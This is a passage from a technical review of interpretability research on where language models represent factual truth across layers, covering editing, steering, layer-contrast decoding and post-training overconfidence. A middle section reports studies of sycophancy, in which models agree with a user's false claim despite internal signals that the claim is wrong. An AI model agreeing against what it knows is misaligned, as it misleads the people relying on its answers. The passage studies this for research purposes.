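Research on editing facts ran into a similar problem earlier. Meng and colleagues had used their noise-and-restore method, known as causal tracing, to choose which weights to rewrite. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts the best place to edit each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J knew, then used Meng and colleagues' editing method to make the model give a false answer, changing one layer at a time. The score was the share of the possible gain in that answer's probability:

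score = (*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before)

Facts that tracing placed at layer 6 were no easier to rewrite there than other facts, and the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8.

Part of the reason is that the edits almost always worked. The average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which closely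 resembles tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries a fact is a different problem from choosing where to edit it. Tracing shows where the fact is carried as the model runs, but an edit to an earlier or later layer can override it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) attributes more of the problem to tracing itself, arguing that it tends to pick out the parts that extract a fact for the output instead of those that look it up, which makes edits less robust. If so, a better way of locating facts might still improve editing.

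Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested edits for truthfulness in Alpaca. They compared the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. When they edited with ITI's own vectors, the chosen heads did much better than the random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained an edit for each set to make true answers more probable than false ones, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 heads they edited one at a time, five worked as well as the larger sets, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

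These trained edits could draw on more than the heads they changed. Each one adds

(*a* · *o*) *b*

to the head outputs, where *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and only *b* has to stay within the selected heads. An edit at a random head could therefore detect a truth signal in neighbouring heads and use the random one only to pass on the change. The experiment shows that a successful edit does not identify where truthfulness is stored, but it leaves open whether the edit needs a truth signal nearby. It also compares sets of heads, not depths.

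### Why the later layers still matter

A successful edit in the middle does not show that the late layers are idle, because most of its effect may pass through them. Suppose steering adds a vector *v* after layer *l*, and let *u* be the difference between the output head's vectors for Olympia and Seattle. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the margin changes by

*u* · *v* + Σ *u* · Δ*F*ₖ

where Δ*F*ₖ is the resulting change in the update from layer *k*, and the sum runs over all the layers after the push. If steering turns Seattle's lead of 0.36 into a lead of 0.44 for Olympia, the margin has changed by 0.80. If *v* contributes 0.05 of that directly, the later layers contribute the other 0.75.

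A general truth direction is the same for every question, so the direct term, *u* · *v*, would favour the same city whether the prompt asked for the capital of Washington State or for its largest city. Only the later layers can turn the same change into support for Olympia in one case and Seattle in the other. This dependence on later layers is even clearer in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. They changed states at the end of a statement and measured the answer at a later position, which the change could reach only through attention in later layers.

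The best layer to change depends on what the added vector contains. A truth direction can fail near the top, even if the late layers normally do much to choose the answer, because few layers remain to translate it into a particular word. Rana's centroid moves already specify the answer, and they worked better the later Rana applied them.

### A sweep that would test the claim

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep is the closest to a direct test for truthfulness, but it takes its directions and test questions from the same benchmark, and its limit on side effects varies by layer. A stronger test would estimate the directions on one collection of factual questions and apply them to others. It would probe every layer both at the answer position and after a finished answer. It would then steer one layer at a time along the mean difference, the best probe's direction and a few directions in between, keeping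 the side effect the same at every layer.

Each layer would also need random directions with that same side effect as controls, because steering in a random direction can itself correct errors. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions that a model had got wrong but answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11 per cent of these errors in Llama and 3 per cent each in Qwen and Gemma. A random direction corrected 6 per cent each in Llama and Qwen and 9 per cent in Gemma. Mean differences computed from shuffled true and false labels would be a stricter control, because they lie along directions in which the model's states actually vary.

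The quantity to compare across layers would be

*E*(*l*) = *S*truth(*l*) − average *S*control(*l*)

where *S* is the number of wrong answers that steering at layer *l* corrects, minus the number of right answers it spoils. Researchers should count refusals separately. With 99 controls per layer, a truth direction that did nothing special would beat all of them 1 per cent of the time. Across 32 independent layers, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be about 27 per cent, so the team should pick the best layer on half of the questions and confirm it on the other half.

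The full middle-layer view predicts that both *E* and probe accuracy peak in the middle layers. Present evidence suggests that *E* peaks but probe accuracy plateaus. To measure how much the later layers contribute, researchers could repeat the best intervention while fixing those layers' updates at their values from the unsteered run. Only the direct term would remain, so any improvement that disappeared would have depended on the later layers.

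## Do late layers strengthen true answers or override them?

The late layers turn a general push towards truth into support for one particular answer, so it matters what else they do to the margin. DoLa assumes that they usually help the true answer. Two rival accounts hold that they amplify whichever answer is ahead, or that they replace a right answer with a wrong one. Research on older models adds a fourth possibility, that they damp every lead. Suppose that one of the two cities is ahead at layer 20 of 32. The accounts differ in what happens to its lead by the last layer:

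| Account | If Olympia is ahead | If Seattle is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers favour the truth | Lead grows | Lead shrinks or reverses |
| Late layers amplify the leader | Lead grows | Lead grows |
| Late layers override the truth | Lead shrinks or reverses | Lead grows |
| Late layers damp the leader | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks |

Each column by itself is consistent with two explanations. If Seattle's lead grows, the late layers may be amplifying that lead or working against the true answer, Olympia. We can tell which only by looking at questions where Olympia was ahead.

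### Confident errors after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* provides the best evidence for amplification. It compares five base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which were further trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each model answered 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 just qualifies, since √(0.99 × 0.92) ≈ 0.954. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version.

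| Model | Confident errors | Confident right answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 4% → 23% |

After post-training, confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Confident right answers also rose, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, which is consistent with post-training sharpening whatever the model was inclined to say. But accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, so post-training also changed some answers. The size of the increase depends on the prompt. In a separate comparison of prompt formats, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 92 to 924 with the chat format, a tenfold rise instead of 35-fold,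 and to 378 without it.

To find where the confidence arises, the researchers applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B and measured the margin between the top two tokens at each layer. The margin stayed at or below 0.3 until about 85 per cent of the way through the model, then passed 4 within three layers. It followed nearly the same curve for right and wrong answers.

Some of that similarity was unavoidable. A token with a probability of 0.95 must lead every rival by at least log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9, so both groups had to end with a large margin. The measurement also shows that the margin appears equally late in both. A steep late rise, which layer contrast favors, is therefore no sign that a confident answer is true. But because the researchers chose both groups by their final outputs, the curves can't show how often the late layers turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

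*The Alignment Paradox* also describes the true answer as suppressed in these errors. The true answer's first token trailed the model's choice by about 10 logits on average, and on PopQA its median rank in the vocabulary was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, which has more familiar subjects, the median ranks were 6 and 5. When the researchers sampled Mistral-7B's answers again with some randomness, it repeated the error 68 per cent of the time and gave the right answer 7 per cent of the time. So most of these errors are unlike the Seattle case, where Olympia is a close second. But a low rank at the output doesn't show that the late layers pushed the true answer down, because the model may never have retrieved it.

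The paper's own probe results also suggest that these errors may be distinguishable in earlier layers, although the paper concludes from its lens curves that they are not. The probes separated 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.74 at layer 8 of 32, rising to about 0.80 at layer 31. They may be detecting obscure subjects, a problem with many correctness probes, but the two groups differ in some way long before the margin grows.

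The proposed cause is preference training, in which the model learns to prefer one response to another. A common form, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(*β* · *Δ*)

where *Δ* measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response compared with its starting point, and *β* is a constant. The loss keeps falling as *Δ* grows, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap, even on facts the model doesn't know. In a deliberately long training run on Mistral-7B, a version that capped this term gave 1,559 confident errors after eight passes through the data, against 2,409 with the standard loss. This is good evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence. It is weaker evidence about the late layers, because the training changes the model throughout. In fact, post-training had already made the predictions at layer 16 much less spread out than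 the base model's.

### Layer contrast on confident answers

If late layers amplify right and wrong answers alike, subtracting an earlier prediction should do little to tell them apart. *The Alignment Paradox* tested this on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers from each of two models, using the simple rule

new logit(*x*) = final logit(*x*) − *α* · earlier logit(*x*)

The researchers tried 24 combinations of model, layer, scaling and strength. Among those that kept at least 97 per cent of the right answers, the best gained 2 to 4 answers overall. One setting, which used the middle of Mistral-7B as the earlier layer, corrected 22 errors but made 16 right answers wrong. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the layer just below the top without rescaling it kept only 2 of the 200 right answers.

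A larger comparison, on 4,422 answers from four models, included an unmodified run as a control. Contrast removed 6.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's confident errors, but rerunning the model unchanged removed 3.7 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 3.4 and 3.2 per cent. The gap was larger in Qwen3-8B, at 5.7 per cent against 0.5, but contrast also turned about a fifth of the right answers wrong.

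These results are evidence against using layer contrast to correct confident errors. The full DoLa method could hardly have done better, because most tokens in these answers must be so probable that its plausibility threshold prevents it from replacing them. The test therefore doesn't show whether contrast helps when the model is unsure of its answer.

### True answers that lose their lead

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, looked for questions on which the model favours the true answer in some layer and then abandons it. TRACE applies the logit lens at every layer and scores each candidate answer by its average log-probability per token. When several candidates compete in different ways across the layers, it looks for the layer *l* with the sharpest preference:

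sharpness(*l*) = lead of the top candidate / (entropy over the candidates + 0.1)

It replaces the final answer with the choice of a layer in the second half of the model if that layer's lead was at least 2.7 times as large as the final layer's and the final layer still spreads its probability widely over the candidates.

In Ranade's main example, Qwen3-14B ranks the true answer to a TruthfulQA question above the false one from the input up to layer 39, but the last layer switches to the false answer, "21 years old". TRACE goes back to layer 31 and recovers the true answer. The false answer leads by only 0.42 at the end, so a small late change was enough to flip the result.

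Another example is the question of what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have. All 15 models in the study end on a stereotype such as "intelligent" or "cunning", although most strongly support the true answer, that zodiac signs are not correlated with personality, at some earlier layer. TRACE corrects 12 of them by going back to an earlier layer, which ranges from layer 31 in one Qwen model to layer 3 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A model has done very little processing after three layers, so that early preference is unlikely to reflect knowledge about astrology. The true answer is a sentence with several common words, while the false ones are mostly single adjectives. Since early lens readings favour common words, the wording alone could put the true answer ahead, but Ranade did not test this.

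The other illustrations have problems too. One gives "yes" as the true answer to whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, but a gin and tonic is based on gin. In another, the true answer, "Vestfold", appears in the question and does best in the earliest layers, where the logit lens often just returns words from the input.

With the same settings for all 15 models, TRACE raised both multiple-choice scores on all three benchmarks, by an average of 12.3 points on MC1 and 8.7 on MC2. Most of this gain did not come from recovering abandoned answers. Two of the benchmarks, both from HaluEval, have only two options per question, and TRACE uses different rules for those. On HaluEval's summarisation benchmark, 13 of the 15 models started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so even random guessing would have raised their scores.

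In six of the models, one of these other rules falls back on layer 0, the word embedding. It accounts for all of their HaluEval gains, which range from 2 to 30 points. Phi-4-Reasoning rose from 26 to 56 per cent on the summaries. These gains, like those in DoLa's word-embedding ablation, can't come from facts that the later layers erased.

The main evidence that late layers override true answers comes from TruthfulQA. When Ranade kept only the rule that goes back to the sharpest layer, the average gain across the three benchmarks was 2.1 MC1 points. That rule never applies to HaluEval's two-option questions, so the gain on TruthfulQA must have been about 6.3 points, nearly all of the full method's 6.7. The rule changed the answer to 37 per cent of the questions, for a net gain of about one correct answer per six changes.

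This is a substantial gain, and the rule uses no information about which answers are true. The result suggests that when the final layer barely favors any answer, an earlier layer that clearly favors one is often a better guide. But a classifier can identify many of TruthfulQA's true answers from their wording, so the earlier layer may have favored them for their style. Scoring the same answers without the question would help separate the effect of style from that of truth. Ranade also tested only multiple-choice scoring, so it is unknown whether using an earlier layer would improve answers that a model writes itself.

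### Misleading prompts and default answers

Overriding may be more common when the prompt contains a false claim. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a mistaken user. The prompts had the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" In Gemma-2-2B, silencing 13 attention heads raised the rate of false agreement from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed accuracy on isolated statements, which went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model often agrees despite it.

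To see when agreement wins, Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts on which the model disagreed with the mistaken user and prompts on which it agreed. At each layer, the measure was

difference = average log-odds when it disagreed − average log-odds when it agreed

In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 at 73 per cent depth and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 at 94 per cent depth and fell to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer, at 1.9, with no earlier peak. Pandey interprets the first two results as signs that these models reach the right answer and then override it, and suggests that in larger models the process is spread over many layers. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different family, so the contrast may have causes other than size.

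A falling difference doesn't by itself show an override. Suppose the log-odds for telling the user "no" fall from 15 to 8 on prompts where the model disagrees and rise from −5 to −1 on prompts where it agrees. The difference between the two groups falls from 20 to 9, much as it did in Gemma, but "no" was never ahead in the second group, and the late layers moved towards it.

Another of Pandey's experiments suggests that some late layers support agreement and others work against it. The experiment removed one feed-forward block at a time from the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B and measured the logit of agreeing minus the logit of disagreeing. Removing the block in layer 78 raised this margin by 4.7, so that block normally works against agreement. Removing the one in layer 70 lowered it by 1.7, so that one normally supports agreement. Of the eight blocks tested from layer 50 upwards, five worked against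 agreement and three supported it, so a single label such as "truthful" or "overriding" wouldn't fit this model's late layers.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) describe an earlier case of overriding in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification tasks with falsely labelled examples. As Pandey summarises the results, intermediate layers arrived at the correct label for a new item, and attention heads in the late layers then copied the wrong label from the examples. The late layers replaced a right answer by following the pattern in the prompt, which is often the best way to predict the next word. This doesn't show that they would replace Olympia with Seattle in a prompt without false examples.

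In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word, using prompts that were not misleading. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most of the models did little better than guessing. Yet in most layers, probes at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the model then answered correctly.

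Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model to track the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the probability of this default by about 30 percentage points. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose answers are close to random, the final layer's effect was about 7 points. They describe this as suppression of the right answer. But their measure would also grow by 0.3 if the default rose from 0.4 to 0.7 while the right answer stayed at 0.2, with no suppression. For Qwen, amplification of a default explains the result at least as well.

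Part of the problem arises before the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was consistently lower at the answer position than at the end of the word, so some of the information about the count had not reached the answer position.

Most of the evidence for overriding therefore comes from wrong answers or from prompts designed to mislead, which can make late layers look worse than they are. Suppose that, in 1,000 questions, the late layers turn 60 right answers into wrong ones and 120 wrong answers into right ones. A study of only the errors would find 60 overrides, even though the late layers raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. None of these studies reports both numbers for ordinary questions. TRACE comes closest because its rule applies to both right and wrong answers, but only where the final layer's prediction is uncertain.

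The evidence best supports the view that late layers strengthen confident answers. They can also override the right answer, particularly when a false claim, a false pattern or a strong default competes with it. DoLa's assumption that late layers favour the truth across questions in general does not have comparable support.

### Damping in older models

Lv and colleagues reported in 2024 that the final layer lowers the probability of correct predictions in models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. They called this an anti-overconfidence mechanism. Attention heads in the final layer added frequent words to the residual stream, and the feed-forward block moved the stream towards an average of the words in the training text. When they weakened these effects, the models became more confident in the facts they recalled.

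The training loss may explain this. A model's loss on each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. Suppose it gives its first choice a probability of either 0.99 or 0.90 and puts the rest on a single alternative. Choosing 0.90 raises the loss by about 0.10 if the first choice is right, but lowers it by 2.30 if the alternative is right. The more cautious prediction therefore has a lower average loss when the first choice is wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time.

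Damping usually leaves the first choice in place. If the last layer halves Olympia's logit lead over Seattle from 2 to 1, Olympia goes from 7.4 times as probable to 2.7 times, and still wins. In a close case, though, a shift towards frequent words could move the better-known city ahead, which would look like an override in the logit lens. Lv and colleagues tested capitals and product developers, so they did not examine this kind of competition. Their finding is now mainly of historical interest, because any damping that remains in post-trained models is too weak to stop thousands of wrong answers from reaching a confidence of 0.95.

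### Why answers seem to appear at two different depths

*The Alignment Paradox* also measures commitment depth, the first layer from which the model's final choice stays ranked first through the last layer. The table gives the averages for confident answers.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 85% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 88% | 89% |
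| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 98% | 98% |

Rana, by contrast, could identify the answer a model was going to give from its internal states 47 to 71 per cent of the way through its layers. If both results are right, the answer is present well before the logit lens detects it.

The mismatch that the tuned lens corrects could explain this. Let *a* be a direction that separates Olympia from Seattle in the middle layers, and let *u* be the difference between the output head's vectors for the two cities. If *a* and *u* are perpendicular, the state can lie far along *a* while the lens shows no margin at all. Now suppose a later layer adds

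*k* · (*a* · *h*) · *u*

to the residual stream, where *k* is a constant. The margin jumps from zero to *k* · (*a* · *h*) · |*u*|², although the layer has only copied information the state already held into a form that the output head can read. Rana's finding that answers remained readable after the removal of the output head's directions supports this explanation. So does the tuned lens, which first showed correct answers in Llama 3 8B well before 85 per cent depth.

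The two definitions would produce a gap even without any change of direction. Rana's onset only requires the state to pick out one of at most 24 answers, and it need not do so reliably. Commitment requires a token to rank first in the whole vocabulary, which has more than 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B, and to stay first in every later layer. If "Olympia" ranks first from layer 18 except at layer 29, where a quotation mark ranks above it, its commitment layer is 30. Such interruptions are plausible, because punctuation and word fragments made up 27 to 39 per cent of the tokens ranked second to fifth in the confident errors.

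If the answer is already present at half depth, a lens margin near zero doesn't mean that the candidates are tied, and a late jump from 0.3 to 4 may partly reflect translation into the output vocabulary rather than amplification. Right and wrong tokens may begin to rise at the same layer because that is where the model starts this translation. The late layers probably do more than translate, however. When Rana moved the state towards the right answer at the onset of the rise, most errors remained, so reaching the right region at that depth doesn't determine the output.

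No one has yet measured both depths on the same questions in the same model. Rana's questions had a small, fixed set of answers, while the commitment depths come from confident answers to open questions, many about obscure people and works. Models may simply settle such questions later. The two studies also used different models, sharing only families such as Qwen, whose generations may differ. The probes in *The Alignment Paradox* don't fill this gap because they predict whether an answer is correct, not which answer the model will give. The explanation that answers are present first and written later fits all the published results, but no one has tested it on the questions where the late surge was measured.
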